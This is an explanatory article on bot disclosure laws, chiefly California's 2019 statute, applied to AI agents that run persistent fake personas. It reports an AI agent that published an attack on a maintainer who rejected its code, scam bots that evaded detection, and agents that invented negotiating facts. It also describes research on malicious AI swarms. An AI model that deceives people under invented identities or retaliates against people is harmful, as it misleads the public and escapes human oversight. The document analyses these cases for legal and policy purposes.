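# Bot disclosure laws and limits on undisclosed AI personas online

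## Bots, personas and agents, and the duty to say what they are

Bot disclosure laws require anyone who uses an automated online account to make clear that it is not a human being. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act more broadly requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Several Asian countries require labels on AI-made material, and the large social networks have their own rules. It is unclear whether any of these laws or rules cover an AI system that runs many social media identities for months or years, each with a human name and a past.

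A bot is an online account whose posts and actions are wholly or mostly automated. Each law narrows that definition differently, while ordinary usage is looser. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found the word used for web crawlers that index pages, chatbots, hijacked computers that send spam, and automated accounts on social networks. This confusion carries over into policy. Writers on social media bots often open by saying that bots create more than half of all web traffic, but most of that traffic comes from crawlers and similar programs that don't interact with people. Gorwa and Guilbeault also distinguish bots from sockpuppets, which are fake identities that people usually run by hand. A sockpuppet can deceive people as thoroughly as a bot can, but a law about automation does not cover one run by hand.

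### From scripts to agents

The simplest bots follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as reposting anything with a certain hashtag, following back every new follower, or answering a keyword with a stock phrase. They tend to post the same text at the same intervals, and platforms have long caught them by looking for this repetition.

A language model removes much of it. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets a bot running and can stop it, gives the model a persona (the name, face, history and manner under which an account presents itself), and the model writes each post from scratch. In mid-2023 the computer scientist Filippo Menczer and colleagues found more than a thousand accounts on Twitter (now X) that posted text from ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. They named the network "fox8" after one of the fake news sites it promoted. The accounts chatted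 with one another and with real users, which led the platform's recommendation algorithm to show them more widely. Botometer, the team's own detection tool, could not distinguish them from human accounts. The team was able to identify them because the coders had failed to filter out posts in which ChatGPT refused a request and described itself as an AI language model.

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, acting through tools or accounts without anyone approving each step. With the right access, it can register accounts, pick their names and pictures, decide what to post, read the reactions and adjust its plan. In practice, scripted bots, AI personas and agents differ in how much a human has decided. Someone who writes a script chooses the words. Someone who runs a model under a persona chooses the character and the message but leaves the wording to the model. An agent's operator may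 choose only the goal.

Real operations fall between these types. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues rank political influence campaigns on four levels. At the lowest, people use AI to draft or translate messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct synthetic personas. At the third, groups of agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. Schroeder and colleagues treat the fourth level as speculative and report no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first. Menczer is more alarmed and believes that such tactics are already in use, but fox8 fits the second level better than the third because its coders set its purpose in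 advance. Menczer also points out that researchers have lost access to the platform data they would need to look for anything more advanced, so their not having found it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### What persistence adds

A persistent persona is one that its operator, or the agent itself, keeps up for months or years, with a memory of earlier exchanges and a following. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) put persistent identity and memory first in their definition of a malicious swarm, and argue that agents that never log off can become part of a community and gradually shift its conversation. Memory lets an account ask in June about the knee injury a follower mentioned in March, and a backstory makes its opinions seem to come from personal experience. By the time the account asks for anything, its followers can judge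 it by months of harmless contact.

The best-documented precedent is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that employed about 400 people in 2015 to post under invented identities. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, one employee's quota per shift was five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts. Another described writing about cakes and favourite music, with an occasional political post.

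One of the personas the agency invented was Jenna Abrams, a plain-spoken young American. The Daily Beast told her story in *Jenna Abrams, Russia's Clown Troll Princess, Duped the Mainstream Media*. The account dated from 2014 and had a personal website, a blog and a fundraising page. It gained nearly 70,000 followers, and newspapers quoted its jokes. In March 2016 a website published an article about an Abrams tweet on Kim Kardashian's clothes. A month later the account told its followers that the American Civil War had been about money, not slavery.

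According to leaked documents that the Senate committee cites, each worker had a target of ten Twitter accounts and fifty tweets a day. At that rate, forty accounts would occupy four people full time, but an agent could run the accounts without them.

How much the effort influenced people is uncertain. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from the agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which one percent of users saw 70 percent of the material. In a simulation by Menczer's group, infiltrating a community worked far better than any other tactic the group tried, but the community's members were simulated too. Persistent accounts plainly gain an audience, but there is little evidence that they change people's minds.

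### Early proposals

The idea of a general duty predates the scandal that made it popular. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a two-part law. Designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself "at the start of any interaction with another agent". Walsh deliberately included software in "another agent", because someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car wants the bot to be told whether the dealer is a machine.

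The name comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh conceded that the act restricted vehicles more than safety demanded and that the railways profited from it. Parliament withdrew the requirement in 1896. But Walsh thought the public had a right to a warning while a technology was new, and accepted that society might one day repeal a Turing red flag law too. Some cases were already difficult. Interactive fiction might be better if the machine could pass for human, and so, more controversially, might companions for the elderly. Walsh placed computer-written text in a grey area because a program that writes company earnings reports does not obviously interact with anyone. Much of social media is in the same grey area. A post may have thousands of readers and no first moment of contact, so a standing notice on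 the profile would reach most of them, unlike a disclosure at the start of a conversation.

Legislators became interested in bots after the 2016 US election. Estimates of the number of bots varied widely, partly because people were counting different things. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, ran a detection program on the 50,000 most active accounts in the Twitter debate and extrapolated to some 400,000 likely bots of any origin, responsible for nearly a fifth of the tweets. Bots post constantly, so a sample of the most active accounts probably overstates their share. Twitter (2018) looked only for Russian-linked automated accounts that had posted about the election and found 50,258, or 0.016 percent of all accounts. It separately counted 3,841 Internet Research Agency accounts, and only about 8.4 percent of their tweets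 concerned the election. Paid people produced much of what alarmed the public in 2016, including the Jenna Abrams account, and a bot law would not have applied to them.

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in a September 2017 New York Times op-ed that an AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human. The Community Voice reprinted the op-ed as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Its examples were fairly innocent: Jill Watson, a teaching assistant on an online Georgia Tech course that students took for a person, and @DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that parodied Donald Trump. The rule therefore applies even when there is no fraud or victim. A companion rule would subject an AI system to every law that binds its human operator, so the operator could not use "My A.I. did it" as an excuse. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*,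 Etzioni's article in Communications of the ACM, names the owner, the operator and the builder as the people who might be held responsible, and relies on existing law to divide the blame among them. That approach is easier to accept for a car crash, Etzioni's example, than for a persona that nobody told the system to adopt.

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic and excerpted by Daily Nous in *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) compared AI systems that pass for human to forged money and called for laws against both making them and "passing along" copies. The argument rests on what Dennett had long called the intentional stance, the habit of explaining a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and aims. People adopt this stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and even experts can hardly stop themselves. If that is right, telling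 users to be careful will achieve little, and the law has to act on manufacturers. Dennett proposed near-indelible watermarks that phones and computers would detect, modelled on the pattern that protects most banknotes, with severe penalties for removing them. Makers would also face strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence or bad intent.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, took the danger seriously but doubted the analogy with forged money. Forged coins mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes, and they sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. States dropped the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century without disastrous results. Schliesser worried more that fear of deception would lead governments to build a surveillance society to deny personhood to the wrong machines.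 This criticism does little to weaken the case for strict liability, since, as Schliesser noted, it is already common in product law. Strict liability would matter most when an account misled people without any human intending it.

### Kinds of rule, and who must obey them

These proposals mix three remedies that later laws mostly keep separate. The first is disclosure, which Walsh and Etzioni asked for, a statement people can perceive that the account or speaker they are dealing with is artificial. The second is a content label, which is closer to Dennett's watermark and marks a particular text, image, sound or video as AI-made, whoever posted it. The third is proof of who is behind an account. This could be a personhood credential, which shows that the holder is one real person without revealing which one, or an agent identifier, a checkable record that ties an AI agent to the system it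 runs on and the person it acts for.

Content labels, bot disclosure and identity checks address different problems, so one cannot replace another. A runner who posts an AI-made picture of a finish line may have to label it, but has no artificial identity to disclose. An AI agent that posts a real photograph of a loaf of bread under a woman's name could comply with every image-labelling rule and still deceive everyone who replies. Proof that a real person opened an account does not show that a person still runs it, because the owner can hand it to a model the next day.

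Legislators must also decide who the law should bind. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment on California's statute, suggests that this may be their most important choice, and lists programmers, users and platforms as the options. California chose users. According to the comment, platforms are awkward targets because American law protects online services from many claims, while individual users may be out of a court's reach.

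Who knows what also matters. The model developer can train a system to admit what it is, but does not normally see which account posts the text, and other people can strip the safeguards from an openly released model. The platform can compare logins and timing across accounts, but has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. The operator usually knows the purpose. The EU's AI Act divides the burden differently, between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses an AI system under their authority for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes.

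### The forty-account example

An invented case allows a direct comparison of the rules. A company's AI agent runs forty accounts on a large social network for a year. Every account has a human name and a human face, and none discloses that it is artificial. For eleven months they discuss running and cooking. In the twelfth they recommend the company's product and comment on a ballot measure, a proposal that voters decide directly. The case has three variants:

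- Variant A: the company ordered human personas.
- Variant B: the company set only a sales goal, and the agent chose the personas itself.
- Variant C: a hobbyist, and not the company, started the agent and then stopped watching it.

A court might distinguish between the variants, though a follower of the accounts would notice no difference. In variant A, somebody decided to deceive, and there may be an instruction that proves it. In variant B, the company wanted sales, and no human chose the false names or asked for an opinion on the ballot measure. Applying any rule that depends on intent then requires attribution, the legal step of treating an agent's act or apparent purpose as that of a person or company. In variant C, the hobbyist is still the operator and can stop the agent, but may not know that the twelfth month's posts exist.

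What triggers the duty also determines when disclosure must begin. A duty triggered by any interaction applies from the first day, when an account comments on a stranger's marathon time. If only a sales pitch or an attempt to sway a vote triggers it, the accounts can spend eleven months gaining followers before they have to disclose anything.

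## California's 2019 bot disclosure statute

California's Senate Bill 1001, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on 28 September 2018, added sections 17940 to 17943 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The law is much narrower than earlier drafts of the bill. It prohibits an operator from hiding that an account is a bot only when the operator aims to deceive someone about the content of a message in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote.

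### The elements

As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account on which "all or substantially all" of the activity is "not the result of a person". It is unclear how much human involvement takes an account outside that definition. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), published by the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, the lawyer Richard Schwartz thinks a customer service account might not be a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, believed that most fraudulent operations combined human and automated activity. One person might run 100 accounts full-time, writing most of the posts but leaving some of the liking and reposting to software.

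The statute defines "person" to include corporations and other legal entities, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are "the result of a person," namely the company. The law would then cover hardly any commercial bots, so a court would probably take "person" in this phrase to mean a human being.

The law applies only when the bot account is on a public-facing website or app, including any social network, and the person it interacts with is in California. The text does not require the operator to be in California. A marketer outside the state who wanted to avoid the law would have to keep Californians from seeing the bot, which AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* describes as difficult.

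The law seems to cover a shop's chatbot on its own small website, though some commentators describe it as limited to large platforms. Schwartz says it applies only to social media platforms with at least 10 million users, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, also describes it as a law about large platforms. The definition of "online platform" does require 10 million monthly US visitors, but the signed law uses that term only in section 17942(c), which exempts the service providers of online platforms from any duty. This disagreement doesn't affect accounts on large social networks.

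Section 17941 then sets three conditions about the operator's state of mind, and each must serve the next:

- The operator intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The operator does so in order to deceive that person, knowingly, about the content of the communication.
- The operator wants that deception to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

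Assembly staff read the sentence the same way. Their floor analysis, in the record of the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), describes the offence as misleading people about an account's identity "in order to deceive" them about content, for purposes related to commercial and political fraud. Summaries of the law often omit the condition about deceiving people about content. After the signing, EFF described it as a law requiring labels on all bots used to influence a sale or a vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) likewise describes the law as a ban on bots that pose as humans for those ends.

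The omission matters because an operator can hide that an account is a bot without telling any other lie. Suppose a bot account with a woman's name and face posts that a pair of running shoes weighs 240 grams and costs $90 this week. If both facts are true, the operator has misled readers about who is speaking and tried to sell them something, but has not deceived them about the content, and may well escape liability. If the account adds that the shoes cured her sore knees, the content is false as well, because a bot has never worn them.

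A prosecutor could argue for a broader reading, in which the content of any recommendation includes the claim that somebody liked the product. That argument is persuasive for personal endorsements. But if hiding that the speaker is a bot always counted as deception about content, the second condition would be redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

An operator who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under section 17941. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot deals with. Schwartz expects the word "bot" in the account's name or biography to be enough. Staff of the Assembly's arts and internet media committee pointed to stricter Federal Trade Commission guidance on advertising disclosures, which favours placing a notice close to the claim and repeating it when people repost the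 message. Under either approach, the operator need not give its own name or disclose any other accounts it runs.

### How the bill narrowed

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced the bill in February 2018 as a placeholder about returning wine to the seller. In March that text was replaced with a bill about bots, sponsored by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Kids Action. Hertzberg wanted people to know whether information came from a human or from "a bot account disguised as one". Five versions followed in just over five months.

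| Version | What counted as a bot | What the operator could not do | What platforms had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Software that a reasonable person could not tell from a human | Use it with the intention of misleading, without disclosure | If they had 50 million monthly US visitors: take reports of suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove them, and send the attorney general bimonthly reports |
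| 26 April | An online account that was automated or designed to resemble a human's | Mislead people about its artificial identity; the law presumed this intent unless the operator disclosed | The same |
| 25 May | An online account designed to resemble a human's | The same, but disclosure now created a presumption of innocence | Much the same, for platforms of any size, with reports to the attorney general only on request |
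| 21 June | An automated account on an online platform, designed to resemble that of a person or company | Hide its identity to deceive people about content, for a sale or a vote | Nothing |
| 24 August | An automated account with all or substantially all activity not the result of a person | The same | Nothing |

The March draft already required an intention to mislead, but it applied regardless of the bot's purpose. Eight business groups opposed it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Internet Association and TechNet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) reports concerns that the definition of a bot might cover technology nobody meant to regulate and that "intention of misleading" was unclear. Hertzberg responded in April by limiting the bill to online accounts and specifying that the misleading had to be about artificial identity. The April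 draft also exempted a company's automated messages to customers who had agreed to receive them.

EFF wrote twice, and in its letter of 12 April, EFF (2018) mainly attacked the duties on platforms. It compared them with the takedown system in American copyright law, under which platforms tend to remove material on request to avoid the risk of a penalty. EFF predicted that trolls would report real people as bots, and that platforms with 72 hours to decide would have little reason to investigate. Labelling an account instead of removing it would not solve the problem, because readers would discount anything a mislabelled person wrote.

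On 21 May EFF objected to the labelling duty itself because the draft covered poetry and satire bots as well as spam, including art that works only if the audience can't tell whether a human runs the account. EFF also warned that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers, and that platforms could not reliably identify a human and a machine working together, known as a "centaur". The amendments of 25 May softened the presumption about intent but kept the platform duties and extended them to small sites. The Senate passed that version by 26 votes to 10.

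The Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection secured the largest cuts to the bill in June. The committee's staff had doubted that the May version would survive a free speech challenge, and EFF had asked for a bill aimed only at harmful bots. The June version removed the platform duties, which both EFF and the business groups had opposed, and added the conditions about content and about a sale or vote. It also removed the exemption for consenting customers and the detailed rules on the form of a disclosure, such as a minimum of four seconds on screen in a video.

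It is unclear whether these cuts satisfied the opponents. The arts and internet media committee recorded that the business coalition had dropped its opposition, and it listed no opponents. A Senate analysis in late August still listed all eight business groups and EFF as opposed, but that list may be out of date, since the analysis also includes a supporter's praise for the user reporting tool that the Assembly had removed in June. Filings collected with the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) show that Facebook, Google and Amazon also lobbied on the bill, but not whether they supported or opposed it.

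The August version of the bill changed the definition of a bot from an account that resembles a person's to one whose activity is almost entirely automated. EFF, which had worked with Hertzberg's office on the amendments, welcomed the change because it protected manually run parody accounts and people who schedule their tweets. The same amendment introduced the 10 million visitor threshold and removed the words "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot, which is why the threshold now restricts so little. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis mistakenly presents the June definition as existing law.

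Consumers Union opposed the bill to the end because it found the definition too narrow, nearly the opposite of EFF's complaint. In a letter of 30 August, it argued that the bill should address artificial amplification more than automation, and noted that it contained no explicit means of enforcement. The Assembly passed the bill that day, 64 to 14, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day, 32 to 7.

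### Who can enforce it

The chapter on bots contains no penalty and does not say who may sue. Schwartz doubts that a person misled by a bot can sue directly under section 17941. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court looked for signs that the legislature intended to allow private lawsuits, and the legislative history of SB 1001 contains none. The only reference to enforcement in that history is an estimate that investigations and prosecutions would cost the state Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars. Schwartz takes this to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

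Anyone who wants to enforce the law therefore has to use another statute. The main candidate is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice and so allows a court to act on a breach of section 17941. The state attorney general, district attorneys and certain county and city lawyers can sue under it and seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after suffering an injury and losing money or property. Private plaintiffs cannot collect the civil penalties, but a court can order the defendant to stop and return what it took.

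*People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020) sets out how such cases could combine the Unfair Competition Law with California's statutory tort of fraudulent deceit. These cases are hard to bring because the victim usually doesn't know who runs the bot. A plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" defendant and then ask for a subpoena requiring the platform to hand over what it knows about the account. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, courts can refuse to unmask a speaker when the plaintiff's claim is weak. Even a successful subpoena may produce only an email address and the location of a rented server. The plaintiff also has to suspect that the account is a bot before suing.

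Stricke considers commercial cases the most likely to succeed, though a wilful attempt to use bots to undermine an election might also be worth pursuing. The political half of the law is hard to enforce in this way because a voter misled by a bot has usually lost no money, and someone who runs bots for a cause may not be engaged in a business practice.

In commercial cases, older laws already cover most of the conduct that the statute prohibits. Schwartz argues that a breach of section 17941 would probably also be fraud or negligent misrepresentation if the victim justifiably relied on the false statement. California's False Advertising Law is even easier to use against a seller. It covers statements that the seller knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading, whether a person or a bot wrote them. It carries the same maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.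 A prosecutor who can prove that an advertisement was false gains little by also proving that the advertiser hid its use of a bot.

This may help explain why a general web search turns up no lawsuit or attorney general action that relied on section 17941, although a search of court databases might find one. Suits over undisclosed or unwanted AI tend to rely on other statutes. In August 2025, for instance, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a proposed class action over an AI assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's. The plaintiff sued under the state's wiretapping law, according to WSGR Data Advisor. AdExchanger reported that many people regarded the bot law as a statement of policy that the attorney general was unlikely to prioritise. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have added penalties and specified who could enforce the law, but it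 stalled in committee in August 2025.

### Variant A

Most of the elements are easy to establish in variant A of the forty-account example, where the company ordered the human personas. The company is a "person" under the statute, the agent writes all the posts, and over a year some of the people who read and answer them will be in California. The order is evidence that the company intended to mislead people about the accounts' identity. Variants B and C have no such order.

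When the accounts recommend the product in the twelfth month, liability again depends on whether the content of each post is false, as "these got me through my first marathon" would be. The same test applies to the comments on the ballot measure if the company ordered those too. A comment that claimed to come from a worried local parent would deceive voters about its content, but one that accurately stated what the measure would cost might not.

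Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the legal essay *Regulating Bot Speech*, said in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human* that it is not always easy to tell whether a bot is proposing a sale or influencing an election, especially when its text is unpredictable. In variant A, a written plan would resolve much of this difficulty. Without one, a prosecutor would have to infer the purpose from the posts.

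The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation per account, the maximum would be $100,000. If each account had published ten unlawful posts and the court counted every post, the maximum would be $1 million.

It is less clear whether the law also covers the eleven months of posts about running and cooking. Section 17941 concerns the purpose of a communication, and the communication need not mention a product. If the company planned from the start to win people's trust and then sell to them, every post was eventually aimed at a sale and would meet the condition about a sale. Many posts would still fail the condition about content. A lentil soup recipe that works does not deceive anyone about its content, but a story about recovering from a knee injury does, because nobody had the injury, and the company's plan connects that story to the later sale. On this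 reading, the law would cover much of the invented life story that makes a persona convincing, but not the recipes.

The company would answer that the connection is too remote. The Assembly's analysis describes the purposes as narrow and links them to fraud, and courts are wary of reading laws that restrict speech broadly. This argument is stronger if the account told the story ten months before its first sales pitch than if it told it the week before. It is strongest if the company did not think of selling until the tenth month, because the earlier posts would then have had no unlawful purpose when the agent published them. The company would still keep the followers those posts had attracted.

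No follower loses money before the twelfth month, so no private plaintiff could sue under the Unfair Competition Law until then. A prosecutor who learned of the plan could sue earlier, because courts can issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition.

The company might instead try to comply by adding the word "bot" to all forty profiles the day before the first recommendation. Section 17941 sets no deadline for disclosure, but someone who began following an account in the second month and sees its posts only in a feed may never look at the profile again. A court could decide that the notice was not reasonably designed to inform that follower.

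## Whose intent counts when an autonomous agent runs the accounts

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Within hours the agent had researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later and denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand.

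Nobody was selling anything or asking for votes, so California's bot law does not cover the episode. It is still the best-documented case of the problem in variants B and C of the forty-account example, where an agent does something no human asked for and the law depends on what somebody intended.

### What the operator ordered and what the agent did

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts with little supervision. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by Shambaugh, quotes at length a statement in which the operator describes telling the agent to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to set reminders to check for replies, and to keep a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. The operator's replies to the agent were five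 to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually wrote back something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The agent's personality came from a text file known in OpenClaw as a soul document. The agent reads the file at the start of each session and may edit it. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. Nothing in it mentioned attacking people. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added, so the agent may have written them.

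Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human newcomers learning to contribute. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, quotes the agent's complaint that its 36 percent speed gain was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25 percent gain was fine. The agent posted a link to the attack in the discussion of its code and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. A day later it published an apology. Shambaugh later reconstructed its activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. He found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came about eight hours after it started.

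Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, whether the operator wrote its combative soul document or the agent had gradually rewritten it. Shambaugh gives a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have, and its style was quite unlike the operator's misspelled prose. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any point in those 59 hours and may have invented the soul document. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent but noted that an operator in full control could trivially prompt a bot to do the same. Shambaugh had strong reason to blame the operator, which makes the 75 percent estimate more credible, although much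 of the evidence for it comes from the operator.

The agent disclosed that it was artificial. Its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, which Shambaugh cited when closing the request, and the attack contained the words "I am an AI". Its GitHub profile, crabby-rathbun, was less direct. It had a human name, a list of scientific specialities, many crab symbols and a copy of OpenClaw's code among its projects, but no plain statement that the account belonged to a machine. None of this revealed who ran the agent. Because Shambaugh already knew the agent was artificial, a disclosure of the kind California requires would have added nothing. The agent's openness also did not make the attack harmless, since about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

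### Who "uses" the bot

Section 17941 makes it unlawful for "any person to use a bot" in the prohibited way. The California Legislature defined "person" broadly, but the definition doesn't cover an AI agent, which is neither a human being nor a legal entity. Even if the agent is the bot, it can't be the defendant, so a prosecutor has to find a person who used it.

Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that the law of several US states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company is a person under California's statute, and a court could order it to pay a penalty. But if no human took part in the company's decisions, the court would have no one's intent to examine.

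In variant B, the company clearly uses the agent, because it set the sales goal and keeps the proceeds. In variant C, the hobbyist could claim that they stopped using the agent when they stopped watching it. A court would probably reject that claim if the agent still ran on the hobbyist's accounts and the hobbyist could shut it down, because otherwise people could escape responsibility by neglecting their bots. The company whose product the agent recommends in variant C has not used a bot, even if it profits.

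The definition of a bot is harder to apply, because it requires nearly all of an account's posts to be "not the result of a person". Even if a court takes "person" to mean a human being, the human who started an agent caused every post it makes. If causing a post were enough, no account would be a bot. "The result of a person" must therefore mean something closer to authorship, which requires a human to have written the post or at least approved it. On that reading, the forty accounts are bots in all three variants.

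This reading gives the company in variant B a reply to the prosecutor. To hold the company liable for what the agent chose to do, the prosecutor may argue that the agent's posts count as the company's own. The company can answer that its own posts are the result of the people who run it, so the accounts are not bots and the statute does not apply.

That reply should fail. Section 17941 applies only to people who use bots, so the legislature must have expected a responsible person behind every bot. Gervais and Nay also argue that attribution works separately for each legal doctrine. A court could treat the posts as the company's when deciding liability and still treat them as automated when applying the definition of a bot.

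The same issue arises when an operator relies on disclosure for protection. The statute protects a person using a bot "if the person discloses that it is a bot". In the Rathbun case, the agent did most of the disclosing, on a site it built and a blog it wrote. An operator who wants credit for an agent's disclosures would have difficulty denying responsibility for its other posts.

### The operator's own purpose

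The most conventional way to prove intent is to look only at what the humans wanted. Section 17941 requires that they intended to deceive, but in variant B they only wanted sales.

Courts rarely have a confession, so they infer intent from conduct and circumstances. A prosecutor would ask for the agent's instructions, the messages to and from it, and any reports the company received. The equivalent records in the Rathbun case would do little to prove intent. The soul document describes a combative character and the operator's replies suggest indifference, but neither suggests a wish to harm Shambaugh. Shambaugh thinks that if the operator wrote the document, the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. Section 17941 requires much more than that.

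American tort law defines intent somewhat more broadly. Someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it. The prosecutor in variant B could argue that an agent told to sell on a social network was practically certain to pose as satisfied customers. An experiment by Gervais and Nay offers some support. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, with broad goals and no script. The agents regularly misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

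This makes unprompted deception foreseeable, but it does not make it nearly certain that an agent will invent forty people. Bluffing about a budget is normal in human negotiations too, and the agents may have picked up the custom. The statute's wording is a further obstacle because it requires the operator to act "for the purpose of" deceiving, and the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks purpose above knowledge. A company can know that its agent will probably deceive people without having that as its purpose.

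The company's position gets worse once it finds out about the deception. Suppose an employee checks the accounts in the third month, sees that the agent is posing as an invented marathon runner, and lets it continue because the persona is popular. A human has then decided to keep up the deception, and a court could infer the necessary purpose from that decision. Rathbun's operator made a comparable choice. After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for days. The operator's apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, applied only if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh personally.

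On this approach, the company in variant B is liable for false sales posts only from the point when someone there knew about the personas and kept them going. If nobody knew all year, the company is not liable. However, a company that pays for marketing and never looks at it may have trouble persuading a judge that nobody knew. Liability for the ballot measure posts requires separate proof that somebody at the company wanted to influence the vote. The hobbyist in variant C is not liable for the twelfth month's posts, because the hobbyist did not know about them and had no purpose that they served.

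### Deliberate ignorance

A company might try to benefit from an agent's lies while making sure it never hears of them. The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant for such cases and treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Gervais and Nay would apply the doctrine to those who deploy an opaque AI system in a high-risk setting and decline to run available tests of its behaviour.

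Rathbun's operator did some things that look like this. The operator told the agent to stop asking questions, which could keep the operator from learning what it was doing. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, but that limited the companies' knowledge rather than the operator's. But the operator had ordered the blog specifically to read about the agent's work, and the doctrine requires suspicion, while nothing indicates that the operator suspected an attack before it happened.

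The outcome in Variant B therefore depends on facts the example doesn't give. If the agent's supplier had warned the company that the agent tended to invent customers, and the company responded by switching off the agent's activity reports, a court could treat the company as knowing about the personas and their false stories. A court could not do so if it had never occurred to anyone that the agent might invent customers.

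Wilful blindness would also satisfy only the word "knowingly" in section 17941, so the prosecutor would still have to show an intent to mislead and a purpose of deceiving. For the sales posts, a court might reasonably infer both, because a company that suspects its agent of lying to customers, wants the revenue and arranges not to look has in effect chosen to sell by lying. The inference is much weaker for the ballot measure, from which the company may have had nothing to gain. The hobbyist in variant C is not liable, because losing interest in an agent is different from taking steps to avoid finding out what it does.

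Gervais and Nay see more promise in recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They argue that as evidence about agents' behaviour accumulates, the people who deploy them will find it harder to deny knowing the risks. That may well be right, but section 17941 does not cover recklessness, so it would matter only under another statute.

### Attributing the agent's apparent purpose

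The law could also treat the agent's own behaviour as purposeful and attribute that purpose to its principal, the person it acts for. Gervais and Nay defend this approach by arguing that legal intent has never depended on access to anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a farm sale that the seller claimed was a joke, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

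Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- how risky the setting is, with finance, healthcare, education and contact with children as examples.

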